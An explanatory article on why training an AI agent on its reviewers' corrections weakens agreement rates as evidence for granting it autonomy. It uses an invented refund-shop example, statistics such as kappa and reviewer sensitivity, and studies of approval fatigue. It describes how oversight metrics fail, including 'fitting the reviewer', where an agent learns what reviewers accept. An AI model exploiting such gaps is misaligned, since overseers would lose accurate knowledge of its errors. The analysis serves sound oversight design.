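# Using the same human review records to train an AI agent and to justify its autonomy

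## Background: human review, agreement rates and independent tests

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other programs, such as looking up an order, sending an email or issuing a payment. Organisations that use such agents often have an employee check proposed actions before they take effect. Engineers can use the records of these checks to train the agent on the cases the employee corrected. Managers can use them to calculate how often the employee found nothing to correct, and treat that share as a sign of whether the agent still needs checking. Each use is reasonable alone, but using the same records for both can cause problems, because a system's results on a test are weak evidence of its ability if it has already learned from that test.

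### How review works

Most production agent systems let a person inspect a proposed action and approve, reject or correct it at certain points, according to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of agent design. Some systems pause before every action that could have consequences. Others let the agent act, then show a person the result before work continues. A third group runs freely until a risk signal appears, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence. The agent's autonomy is therefore a setting in the surrounding software, and an organisation can change it for each task.

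LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes how human review works in a widely used framework for building agents. The developer lists the tools that need approval. When the model proposes to use one of them, the program saves its state and stops until a person answers. If the reviewer approves the action, it runs as proposed. The reviewer can instead edit its details, such as the recipient of an email, and the model then receives a note that a reviewer replaced its call. If the reviewer rejects the action, the program cancels it and sends the model the reviewer's reason, if there is one.

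For each reviewed case, a *review record* stores the agent's proposal, the reviewer's decision and any corrected version. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano et al., 2026) reduces this record to three items: the context x, the agent's response y and the version y′ that the user kept. If the user changed nothing, y′ equals y, which the paper calls an "empty edit". A *disagreement* is a reviewed case in which the reviewer rejected or changed the proposal. The *agreement rate* is the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer accepted the proposal unchanged. A rejection without a correction counts as a disagreement but provides no y′, so engineers can learn less from it than from an edit.

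### The refund agent

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives refund approval as an example of work that suits an agent, because it requires judgement and has many exceptions. It also lists large refunds among the actions that need human oversight "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". An organisation then has to decide what would justify that confidence.

In an invented example, an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, the order history and the shop's policy, then proposes what to do. A reviewer sees every proposal. One customer returns a jacket 34 days after delivery, but the policy allows only store credit after 30 days. The agent proposes an $80 refund, and the reviewer changes it to $80 of store credit. The review record contains the request, the agent's proposal and the reviewer's version.

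In one month the reviewers handle 10,000 cases and disagree with the agent in 670 of them. The agreement rate is (10,000 − 670) / 10,000, or 93.3%. The shop's manager has decided to drop review once the rate reaches 98%. At the same volume, that means at most 200 disagreements a month, 470 fewer than now. A decision to let the agent act with less human review than before is a *promotion*.

The agreement rate depends on the reviewers as well as on the agent. A hurried reviewer who approves a wrong refund raises the rate, so *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats edit rates, rejection rates and approval times as evidence of whether human approval is working. The *true error rate*, which nobody at the shop observes directly, is the share of all cases in which the agent's proposal was wrong, whether or not anyone noticed.

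### Learning from corrections

The 670 disagreements are attractive training material because they cost nothing extra, concern the shop's own customers, and show where reviewers thought the agent fell short.

A language model's output depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest form, engineers give the model each context x with the corrected version y′ and adjust the weights to make the corrected version more probable. They look for the model π that maximises the average of log π(y′ | x) over the stored cases. After training on the jacket case and others like it, the model should propose credit for late returns more often.

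A second method also uses the original proposal. A reviewer who changed y into y′ evidently preferred y′, so the two versions form a preference pair. Methods such as direct preference optimisation raise the probability of y′ relative to y without assuming that y′ is the best possible answer, which matters when reviewers fix only part of what is wrong.

Misra and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with preference training on a summarisation task, using a language model to play the user. "Strong" users edited each summary to meet all their preferences, while "weak" users attended to only some. The researchers then gave each trained model 200 further examples and measured how much a strong user still changed, relative to the length of the response, so lower scores are better. The untrained model scored about 0.95. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the score to 0.54 with strong users' edits,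 but only to 0.93 with weak users' edits. Preference training scored 0.83 with weak users' edits and 1.08, worse than no training, with strong users' edits. Real reviewers may behave differently from simulated ones, but what a model gains from corrections seems to depend a good deal on how thorough the correctors were.

An organisation can also use corrections without changing the model's weights. With *decision memory*, the software stores past corrections and shows them to the model when it handles a new case. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) makes this the first of two phases, in which stored corrections steer the agent within hours and their effect is fully reversible. The second phase, fine-tuning, begins once enough corrections have accumulated. Similarly, in *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling* (2026), an engineer's correction becomes a written rule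 in the agent's memory to prefer the corrected value on similar inputs.

Real systems combine these methods. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an Airbnb system in which support staff's edits to machine-written case notes are added to later prompts immediately and used afterwards for fine-tuning. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes another Airbnb system that is retrained using staff decisions to adopt or decline suggested replies, and reports a higher adoption rate as one of its results.

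### Why a test must be independent of training

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses two students to explain the problem. One memorises the answers to previous years' exams. The other has a poor memory but is good at spotting patterns, and gets 90% of questions right. If the exam reuses old questions, the memoriser scores 100%. On new questions, the memoriser may be lost, while the other student may well still score 90%. Someone who used the exam with old questions to choose the student better at new ones would therefore choose the wrong student.

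The agreement rate is the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer accepted the agent's proposal. The manager wants to know the probability that a reviewer would accept the agent's proposal on a future refund request. Assume that each request is a random draw from those the shop receives, and that the engineers fixed the model without any knowledge of the cases used to calculate the rate. Each of those cases then had the same chance of ending in agreement as a future case has, so the agreement rate estimates the future rate with no systematic error, as long as the requests and the reviewers stay much the same.

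Random error remains, but it shrinks as cases accumulate. According to *Dive into Deep Learning*, 10,000 cases are enough to estimate any error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. For a disagreement rate near 6.7%, the same formula gives a margin of about half a point. Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation for a rise in agreement from 93.3% to 98%.

An agreement rate on past cases is a sound estimate of the rate on future ones only if the model was fixed without knowledge of those past cases. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), a study of image-recognition benchmarks, calls this condition "arguably the core assumption underlying machine learning". Suppose, as an extreme example, that the shop's engineers give the refund agent a lookup table with the reviewers' final version of all 10,000 cases and change nothing else. If they replay the month,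 the agent scores 100%. The table has no entries for next month's requests, so the rate on those is 93.3% again. The 100% is a correct average over the old cases, but it does not estimate the rate on future ones. A larger table would not fix this, because the error is systematic.

A lookup table is a crude form of decision memory, and it shows why the condition applies to the whole agent, including its stored corrections and instructions. A test may not be independent even if the agent's weights have not changed.

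The standard remedy is a *holdout*, data that engineers keep out of training and use to measure performance. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), another textbook, advises keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. Engineers commonly also set aside a validation set for comparing versions during development, so that the test set stays untouched. Some institutions hold the test data for developers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) has launched a programme that tests volunteered AI models on blind data in a closed environment, to reduce the risk that the models have been trained on test material.

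Training and test data can be dependent even when they are kept in separate files. IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), guidance from an international forum of regulators, recommends that developers address all potential sources of this dependence, including factors related to patients, sites and how the data were acquired. At the refund shop, one customer may write three times about the same order, or a faulty batch of headphones may produce forty nearly identical complaints. A random split would put some of these messages in the training data and others in the test data. The guidance also recommends controls against overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples more closely than the general pattern behind them, whenever developers retrain a product already in use. Training the refund agent on its corrections would be retraining of this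 kind.

There is some evidence that the vault rule is stricter than it needs to be. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, recounts how researchers put test sets on the internet and competed on them constantly for years, yet still made real progress. The rankings of models held up, in that a model that did better on one well-known image dataset tended to do better on others. The accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets. With language models, the rankings have also become less dependable, because one model may have trained on more test-like material than another. This history is somewhat reassuring for a manager choosing between two refund agents, but much less so for one with a 98% threshold, who relies on the absolute figure.

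### When the rate passes 98%

If the shop's engineers train the refund agent on the 670 corrections and its agreement rate then passes 98%, what does that show?

The agent may have improved. The corrections contain information about the shop's policy, and a model that has learned to offer credit for late returns should need fewer of them. But an agent can also reach the threshold with little or no such improvement. *Leakage* occurs when information from the cases used for measurement reaches the model beforehand, through training or decision memory, so the agent's score includes answers it already had. *Adaptive reuse* occurs when engineers test successive versions on the same cases and use earlier results to guide later choices, until a version passes partly because it suits those cases. *Fitting the reviewer* occurs when the model learns what reviewers accept, which can raise the agreement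 rate even on new cases while the errors that reviewers overlook remain.

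## Systems that train on corrections and promote on agreement

The refund shop plans to train the agent on reviewers' corrections and promote it once agreement passes 98%. Published advice on building agents includes both steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval tiers in which routine actions run automatically and risky ones wait for a person. It suggests that software can learn the boundaries between tiers from the user's behaviour, so an agent stops asking about web searches if the user always approves them. It also treats the user's edits to the agent's output as a training signal.

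Two recent designs, the Digital Apprentice and a protocol named CHAP, specify in some detail how the same review records would be used to train an agent and to justify its autonomy. Airbnb and NVIDIA trained systems on feedback from live use but did not use that feedback to reduce human review. One formal model uses approvals to decide when an agent may act alone but does not train the agent.

### A promotion rule based on corrections

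In the Digital Apprentice, autonomy belongs to a single skill, so an agent could be free to answer delivery questions but not to issue refunds. Weber and Taneja define four tiers:

- Observe-only: the agent studies examples of people's work and produces nothing.
- Sandbox: the agent writes drafts in isolation, and a supervisor reviews all of them.
- Draft: the agent prepares outputs for real use, and a person approves each one before it has any outside effect.
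- Autonomous: the agent carries out the skill under continuous monitoring, and a person steps in only for exceptions.

Moving from observation to the sandbox takes only a person's authorisation after a set number of sessions. Later promotions depend on the correction rate. The software divides the agent's outputs on one skill into windows of N consecutive outputs, with no overlap between the windows used for promotion. For a window W, the correction rate is

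ρ(W) = (outputs in W that needed a human correction) / (all outputs in W).

If a plain rejection counts as a correction, this is one minus the agreement rate. With one window per month, the refund agent starts at ρ = 670 / 10,000 = 6.7%.

A skill moves up a tier when it meets these conditions:

1. The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier: ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋₃).
2. The correction rate is at or below a fixed limit.
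3. If the organisation has a validated quality scorer, a large enough proportion of the window's outputs reach the scorer's threshold.
4. A person has recorded an explicit authorisation.

Suppose the shop sets the limit at 2%, to match its 98% threshold, and has no quality scorer. If the monthly correction rates are 6.7%, 5%, 3.5% and 1.9%, the agent meets both numerical conditions in the fourth month, and the manager can authorise the promotion. The agent would also qualify with rates of 6.7%, 1.2%, 1.6% and 1.9%, even though the rate rose in each of the last two months, because the rule doesn't count the months in between.

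Weber and Taneja chose a gap of three windows to allow for normal variation while still detecting real improvement. But because the rule requires improvement, an agent that needed no corrections in either window would fail. The rule suits an agent that starts out imperfect and gets better, most obviously by learning from its corrections.

The software automatically demotes a skill if its correction rate exceeds a separate limit or if the agent is too uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. In the autonomous tier, however, people review only exceptions, so a wrong refund that nobody opens produces no correction. The correction rate may stay low after promotion only because fewer people are checking. The uncertainty limit and the system's other monitoring then have to catch more of the problems.

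### The same corrections as training data

The agent also learns from the corrections that determine ρ, first through decision memory and later through fine-tuning. The software stores each correction as a preference pair. Fine-tuning begins when the pairs pass thresholds for volume and statistical significance, which Weber and Taneja leave to future work. If the quality scorer detects a decline after an update, the system rejects the update.

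The system also trains on approvals. It gives a preference record full weight whether the person corrected the output or accepted it, while a comparison made only by an automatic scorer gets a weight between 0.2 and 0.5. The design is meant to produce preference data from every human decision, so at the refund shop all 10,000 reviewed cases would become training data, including the 9,330 in which the reviewer changed nothing.

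The jacket case shows how the two uses connect. When the reviewer replaces the $80 refund with store credit, the correction slightly raises that month's ρ and enters decision memory. A week later, another customer returns a coat after 33 days. The software shows the agent the jacket case, the agent proposes store credit, and the reviewer accepts, which lowers ρ and creates another preference record. Both records may later go into fine-tuning, and the correction rate in a later window helps determine whether the agent still needs a reviewer.

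The agent makes each proposal before the reviewer responds, so it cannot have learned the reviewer's answer to that case. This is much better than replaying old cases after training on them. But the agent's memory keeps changing during the window, so ρ describes a series of slightly different agents, and many later cases may closely resemble stored ones.

The quality scorer may not be independent either. Weber and Taneja list several ways to build the scorer that ranks the agent's candidate outputs, and one of them measures similarity to examples people have already approved. If an organisation also used such a scorer to decide promotion, the quality condition would partly measure how closely the agent imitates its training data.

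The correction rate also falls when reviewers stop checking carefully, a weakness that Weber and Taneja do address. They recommend monitoring reviewers' engagement and running periodic "seeded checks", in which the organisation plants known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* raises the same concern, noting that when reviewers approve an agent's work as a formality, the agent already has more autonomy than its settings suggest.

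They do not propose setting aside any reviewed cases for measurement or discuss how training on corrections affects the correction rate's value as evidence. Seeded checks would not solve this problem, because even a perfectly attentive reviewer could be judging the agent on cases much like those in its memory.

The experiment in The Digital Apprentice did not test the promotion rule, so it does not settle how serious the problem is. It used 40 to 60 prompts per condition and a language model as the judge. The mean quality score rose from 0.717 with plain document retrieval to 0.957 after the system had built its guidance from an expert's materials. The paper is good evidence that engineers propose using the same review records for training and promotion, but it provides no data on how promoted agents later perform.

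### A common record for training and promotion

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a standard format for recording work shared by people and agents. When a reviewer changes an agent's draft, the software stores an "override" containing the original, the edits, the result, and the reviewer's name, reasons and descriptive tags. An optional flag records whether the reviewer kept the agent's underlying decision. A reviewer who only softens the wording of a refund email has kept the decision, while the reviewer in the jacket case replaced it.

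The flag could make training more precise, because frequent wording changes and frequent decision changes need different fixes. Shahid and colleagues describe the override as a supervision signal because it contains a corrected output, and they include "carefully governed fine-tuning datasets" among the uses of override analysis.

The protocol also uses overrides as evidence for promotion. An agent starts in shadow mode, where the software records its output but does not deliver it. In trial mode, the software can deliver the output, but people review every result. In production mode, the organisation's policy determines how much people review. The protocol recommends basing promotion on evidence that includes the agreement rate, the override rate, incidents, and whether performance is stable across shifts and teams. It sets no numerical thresholds because acceptable risk varies between fields.

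A sample promotion procedure requires a minimum number of tasks, no critical incidents or policy violations, override and rejection rates below set limits, and a person's approval. These figures are calculated separately for each version of the agent. If the shop gave its retrained refund agent a new version number, the agent would have to build a new record, which the Digital Apprentice's rule does not require. But the procedure includes no check of whose corrections trained the new version or whether the same people are now judging it.

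One of the protocol's illustrative examples combines both uses without any fine-tuning. An editor at a small company corrects marketing copy drafted by an agent. After two months, 62% of the recorded overrides are tagged as rewritten opening lines. The team changes the agent's prompt to ban three kinds of opening, and the number of clichés falls the next month. The agent stays in trial mode until the pattern of tags looks stable, then moves to production, where the editor only spot-checks its work. The numbers are invented, but the improvement would be real by the editor's standards. The fall in corrections would be much weaker evidence about mistakes that the editor never tags, such as a wrong price.

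Shahid and colleagues warn against assuming that overrides are correct, because reviewers may be rushed, biased or inconsistent. They leave open when overrides can safely guide changes to a model. But even flawless corrections would create a problem if the organisation also used them to test what the agent had learned.

### Systems that use feedback for one purpose

Airbnb's Agent-in-the-Loop system uses feedback for training and measuring the results, but not for promotion. Zhao and colleagues collected feedback from 40 customer support staff on more than 5,000 cases. For each case, staff compared two suggested replies and recorded whether they adopted one and why. They also rated the documents the system retrieved and identified missing information. This feedback went into retraining, and the time between model updates fell from three months to weeks.

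The researchers divided the data by time, using 90% for training and 10% for testing. On the test set, the score for helpful replies rose from 0.658 to 0.713, and the score for correct replies rose from 0.851 to 0.882. In direct comparisons, people preferred the fine-tuned model's reply 60% of the time and the original model's 33% of the time. Staff adoption of suggestions rose by 4.5%.

Splitting the records by time keeps the test cases out of training, but similar human judgements still appear in both sets. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model only on replies that staff had both clearly preferred and adopted. It scored 0.137 on citations, compared with 0.109 for a model trained on clear preferences alone, but it scored lower on helpfulness. Adoption can therefore shape a model whose success is then measured by its adoption rate. The helpfulness score also comes partly from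 a model trained on people's preferences. Adoption records are imperfect too. When checkers compared them with what staff told customers, the agreement score was 0.775.

These weaknesses matter less at Airbnb than they would at the refund shop, because Airbnb's support staff still decide what to send. They can reject a poor suggestion even if the adoption rate overstates the model's quality.

*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar training loop at NVIDIA, for an internal assistant that serves more than 30,000 employees. Nobody approves its answers in advance, but employees can rate them afterwards. Over three months, the team collected 729 positive and 495 negative ratings.

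Some failures came from the router, the component that sends each question to one of seven specialised systems. A language model flagged 140 possible routing errors, of which 32 were real. The team added these 32 corrections to 729 other examples, removed duplicates, and split the remaining 685 into 60% for training and 40% for testing. Fine-tuning raised the score of a model with 8 billion weights from 14% to 96%, the same as the 70-billion-weight model it replaced.

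The 96% may measure imitation of the old router more than correct routing. There are 729 other examples and also 729 positive ratings. If these are the same cases, most of the "correct" answers are the old router's choices. The old router would then automatically score about 729 / 761, or 96%, and the new one could match it by copying those choices.

The team also improved the component that rewrites employees' questions before a search. They read 250 negatively rated cases, found ten suitable examples and used four of them to prompt a larger model, which generated 5,000 synthetic examples. They used 80% of these for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. Accuracy rose from 73.8% to 77.5%, but the training and test examples all came from the same four cases. The team also maintains a separate set of about 300 questions with known answers. The assistant scored 4.2 out of 5 for correctness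 on this set before the changes, but the paper doesn't report a score after them.

NVIDIA used the test results to support replacing one model with another. The assistant already answered employees directly, so there was no human approval step to remove.

The opposite arrangement uses approvals only to decide when an agent may act alone. Ou (2026), in *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning*, proposes a separate program, or gate, that learns from a person's past approvals and denials. The agent learns nothing from them. For a proposed action x, the model assumes that

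Pr(approve | x) = Φ(f(x)),

where f(x) represents the person's tolerance for the action's risk, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The gate estimates f from past decisions and assumes that similar actions have similar values. If a reviewer approves a $15 refund for a late parcel, the gate becomes more confident that the reviewer would approve a $16 one. It allows an action when the estimated probability of approval is above an upper threshold, blocks it when the probability is below a lower threshold, and asks the person otherwise.

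Ou tested the gate on simulated users in six runs of 1,500 decisions each, covering 18 software tools. The program scored every decision before it received the user's answer. In the middle part of each run, which Ou also used to tune the thresholds, the gate decided 68% of cases itself with 97.3% accuracy and wrongly allowed actions at a rate of 2.4%. In the final part, with the thresholds fixed, it decided 64% of cases with 99.7% accuracy. Accuracy means agreement with the simulated user's tolerance for risk, so the results do not show whether the approved actions were correct.

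The simulation also showed a problem with learning only from uncertain cases. Once the gate is confident about a type of action, it stops asking about it, so it cannot detect if the person later becomes less tolerant. Accuracy on borderline decisions was 78.4% when Ou chose questions at random and 76.5% when the gate asked only about uncertain cases. The difference is small and varies between runs, but random questions did at least as well on average. At the refund shop, a similar gate might stop asking about small refunds and miss a later change in policy.

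An organisation can also set an agent's autonomy without using agreement rates. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions by risk and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically, while high-risk or irreversible ones need approval. The system logs reviewers' decisions for compliance and governance. Under this scheme, a high agreement rate would not by itself let an agent issue large refunds without approval.

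### Why training weakens the case for promotion

The argument against relying on agreement after training has three premises and a conclusion.

1. What justifies a promotion is how the agent will act on future cases that nobody reviews. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying agents in companies, divides the reliability of a combined human and AI system into two parts. If c is the share of cases that the agent completes alone, s its success rate on those cases, and h the success rate on cases sent to reviewers, then overall reliability is c × s + (1 − c) × h. While reviewers check every refund, c is 0 and reliability equals h. If the shop drops review entirely, c is 1 and everything depends on s. Against this premise, one could argue that oversight rarely ends with promotion: Anthropic's measurements, as described in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*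 (2026), suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often.

2. The agreement rate is evidence of that future performance only if the cases and the reviewers' judgements are independent of training. Leakage compromises the cases, and fitting the reviewer compromises the judgements. A critic could reply that independence is a matter of degree, and that a slightly compromised rate can still be informative.

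3. Training on review records breaks this independence. Even if the shop measures agreement only on later cases, some will closely resemble the training cases, and the reviewers who wrote the corrections will usually judge the results. The premise is too strong, however, for an organisation that tests its agent on new, unrelated cases and has different people judge them.

4. So an agreement rate measured after such training supports promotion less than the same rate would have before. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often a good agent reaches 98% than a bad one. Suppose 90% of agents that are ready for promotion would reach it, compared with 1% of agents that are not. Reaching 98% then favours readiness by 90 to 1. If training on review records lets 10% of unready agents reach the threshold, the same result favours readiness by only 9 to 1. The shop could still have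 better grounds for promoting the agent after training than before, because the corrections may have made it more accurate.

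## What an agreement rate measures and which cases it counts

An agreement rate is limited evidence even when nobody trains on the review records. Reviewers miss some errors and change some correct proposals. The rate also depends on which cases reach a reviewer and how the organisation treats disputed ones. Suppose the refund shop has not yet trained its agent on any corrections, and the manager wants to know what 93.3% agreement means.

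### Agreement, correctness and safety

A proposal is correct when it follows the shop's policy and fits the facts of the order, whether or not the reviewer accepts it. A reviewer may accept a proposal to offer store credit for a late return without noticing that the jacket arrived torn, which entitles the customer to a full refund. That case counts as an agreement, although the proposal was wrong. Another reviewer may rewrite an email from the agent that was already fine, and that case counts as a disagreement.

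Medical regulators face the same problem when a company compares a new diagnostic test with an older, imperfect one. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) includes an example with 220 patients. The two tests agreed on 211 of them, or 95.9%. But according to the reference standard, the best available method for finding out who has the condition, both tests were wrong about 7 of those 211. At the refund shop, the reviewer corresponds to the older test.

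Low agreement is ambiguous too. A new test will agree poorly with an older one if it is either much worse or better, and FDA points out that no statistical method can determine which from the agreement figures. If the refund agent correctly applied a warranty rule that most reviewers had forgotten, its agreement rate would fall.

An agreement rate doesn't show how safe an agent is, because safety depends on how much harm the errors do. If one agent makes 200 errors a month that each cost the shop $10, and another makes 20 that each cost $2,000, the first loses the shop $2,000 a month and the second $40,000. Yet if reviewers caught every error and changed nothing else, the first agent would have an agreement rate of 98% and the second 99.8%.

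An overall rate also doesn't show which kinds of cases produce the disagreements. In another of FDA's examples, two new tests each agree with an older test on 552 of 572 patients, or 96.5%. One matches 40 of the older test's 59 positive results, while the other matches 40 of 41. FDA therefore recommends reporting agreement separately for positive and negative results. The refund shop could do the same for requests that reviewers paid and those they refused. If refusals are rare, an agent that would pay a third of them can still have a high overall rate.

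### Raw agreement and kappa

An agent needs no skill to reach high agreement if most cases have the same answer. Suppose reviewers grant a full refund on 95% of requests. A program that proposed a full refund every time would agree with them 95% of the time, which is higher than the refund agent's 93.3%.

Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

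κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

pₑ is the agreement expected if the two parties decided independently, each giving every answer as often as it actually did. The program that always proposes a refund has pₑ = 1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05 = 0.95. Its observed agreement is also 0.95, so its kappa is 0, whereas perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

Kappa is zero for a program that always gives the same answer, but it still depends on how common errors are. Suppose two reviewers mark the same proposals as right or wrong, and their mistakes are independent. Each catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 2% of the correct proposals. The table shows how well they agree when errors are common, less common and rare.

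| Proposals that are wrong | Raw agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90.5% | 71.0% | 0.67 |
| 7% | 94.1% | 86.2% | 0.57 |
| 1% | 95.8% | 94.6% | 0.22 |

If 7% of proposals are wrong, and each reviewer flags 80% of the wrong ones and 2% of the correct ones, each reviewer flags 0.8 × 7% + 0.02 × 93% = 7.46% of all proposals. Two people flagging independently at that rate would agree on 0.0746² + 0.9254² = 86.2% of cases. The reviewers actually agree on 94.1%, so kappa is (94.1 − 86.2) / (100 − 86.2) = 0.57.

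The reviewers are equally good in all three rows. Raw agreement rises as errors become rarer because more of the proposals are correct, and reviewers seldom differ over those. Kappa falls because chance agreement rises faster than raw agreement, and because false alarms make up a growing share of what the reviewers flag. In its 220-patient example, FDA shows that raw agreement rises from 95.9% to 97.5% if the share of patients with the condition drops from 23% to 7% and both tests work exactly as before. Kappa, calculated from the same counts, falls from 0.87 to 0.81. FDA discourages companies from relying on either figure alone.

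At the refund shop, a change in the mix of requests can therefore look like a change in the agent. In January, many requests are late returns of Christmas presents, which the agent often gets wrong. By March most requests are simple again, and the agreement rate is higher even though the agent and the reviewers are the same.

### From disagreements to true errors

If the shop knew how often its reviewers made mistakes, it could work back from the disagreement rate to the true error rate. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, give the relation that this requires. They work at Meta, where people and language models both judge how well AI agents serve the customers of other businesses. In their formula,

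observed positive rate = false positive rate + net detection rate × true prevalence.

At the refund shop, a "positive" is a proposal that the reviewer rejects or changes, so the observed positive rate is the disagreement rate. The true prevalence is the agent's actual error rate, e. Let S be reviewer sensitivity, the share of the agent's errors that reviewers catch, and let F be the false positive rate, the share of correct proposals that they reject or change. Reviewers then disagree with S × e + F × (1 − e) of all proposals, or F + (S − F) × e. S − F is the *net detection rate*. It is 1 for perfect reviewers and 0 for reviewers whose decisions are unrelated to whether the proposal is right.

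Suppose the shop's reviewers catch 60% of errors and change 1% of correct proposals, a net detection rate of 0.59. The disagreement rate is 6.7%, so the true error rate is (0.067 − 0.01) / 0.59 = 9.7%. In a month of 10,000 cases, the agent makes 966 errors. Reviewers catch 580 of them and also change 90 correct proposals, for a total of 670 disagreements. The other 386 errors are among the 9,330 proposals that reviewers accepted.

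A reviewer's overall accuracy can hide a low net detection rate. At this shop, someone who approved every proposal without reading it would be right 90.3% of the time and have a net detection rate of zero. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found a similar pattern when language models judged each other's answers to exam questions. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of the time in judging GPT-5.5's answers. But GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted everything would have done nearly as well. They calculated that, even under favourable assumptions, correcting for the judge's mistakes would take four times as many human-checked answers as measuring GPT-5.5's accuracy directly.

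Imperfect reviewers also make improvement harder to see. If S and F stay constant, the disagreement rate changes by only the net detection rate times the change in the true error rate. If the refund shop's true error rate fell by five points, its disagreement rate would fall by about three. The shop can correct for this by dividing the change in disagreements by 0.59, but doing so also magnifies random error.

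Luo and Gao conclude that agreement is not "fidelity", their term for accuracy against labels that experts have independently checked. One of their reasons is that agreement between reviewers can fall while their work gets better. Two reviewers who approve everything agree perfectly. If both start looking for errors and each finds some that the other misses, they agree less often but catch more. Luo and Gao also note that agreement measures corrected for chance still depend on how common errors are and do not measure correctness.

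Meta's automated judges had been in use for over a year, and every measurement of the system's separate parts looked acceptable. But when the team first audited the whole system, the judges' net detection rate for failures caused by the agent was −0.022, no better than chance. At the final audit it was 0.550, compared with 0.611 for people doing the same task. For failures caused by missing business information, the judges scored 0.686 and the people 0.553. These figures come from one company and have no margins of error, but they suggest that 0.59 is a plausible value for trained reviewers.

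Later in the same project, the reviewers' labels no longer differed from the audit labels. Luo and Gao call the reviewers' accuracy from then on "unmeasurable rather than perfect" and advise against reporting a net detection rate for that period. A month with no disagreements at the refund shop would be equally hard to interpret, because the agent might have made no errors or the reviewers might have stopped finding them.

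### Why reviewer sensitivity changes

The shop can correct its disagreement rate only if it knows S and F for that month, and S can change a lot. If reviewer sensitivity fell from 60% to 10% while the agent stayed the same, reviewers would catch 97 of the 966 errors and still change 90 correct proposals. The agreement rate would rise from 93.3% to 98.1%, which is high enough to promote the agent.

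People who approve nearly everything they see may stop looking closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue" among users of Claude Code, an agent that writes software and asks permission before it runs commands. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high rate does not prove carelessness. But Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

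Anthropic published these results to support replacing manual approval with automated checks, and the testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they were not working on their own projects. The decline within sessions is still a warning for a shop whose reviewers see hundreds of refunds a day. Rejection rates may also depend on what people are asked to approve. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, perhaps because plans come up less often than single commands and invite more thought, or because they contain more to object to.

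Habits also change over months, as users gain experience. *Measuring agent autonomy*, jc-aiwiki's summary of Anthropic's 2026 study, reports that new users let Claude Code run without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions do so in over 40%. The interruption rate also rises, from 5% to about 9%. According to the study's text, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the product asks users to approve every action by default, so part of the rise in sessions run without asking may come from users adjusting the settings to their preferences. Experienced users may therefore be supervising differently rather than less. But an action that nobody looked at should not count as agreement, even if the software logs it as approved.

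People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, using images of white blood cells, some of them cancerous "blast" cells. They first reanalysed an experiment in which students missed an average of 51.1% of the blast cells when only 10% of the images showed them.

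A majority vote made detection slightly worse. If each person independently spots a blast cell with probability p, a majority of three spots it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is 0.484 when p = 0.489. A vote helps only when the typical voter is more likely to be right than wrong, so a shop whose reviewers miss most of the rare errors would not solve the problem by adding reviewers with the same habits.

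The researchers then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. They randomly divided the platform's users into four groups, and 290 people took part. Participants received no feedback on two thirds of the images, and in every group 20% of these showed blast cells. They learned the right answer for the remaining third, of which 20% showed blast cells in two of the groups and 50% in the other two. Within each pair, one group answered yes or no and the other gave a probability.

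When 20% of the images with feedback showed blast cells, participants missed about 35–40% of the blast cells and wrongly flagged about 10–15% of the other cells. When 50% did, they missed fewer blast cells and wrongly flagged more of the other cells. The images without feedback had the same mix in every group, so the difference came from people's willingness to call a cell a blast, which depended on how often they had recently been told that one was there. Image-recognition models trained on the participants' answers also learned the bias. In the yes-or-no group with 20% blast cells in the feedback, the combined answers of nine people missed 28% of blast cells, and models trained on those answers missed 24%.

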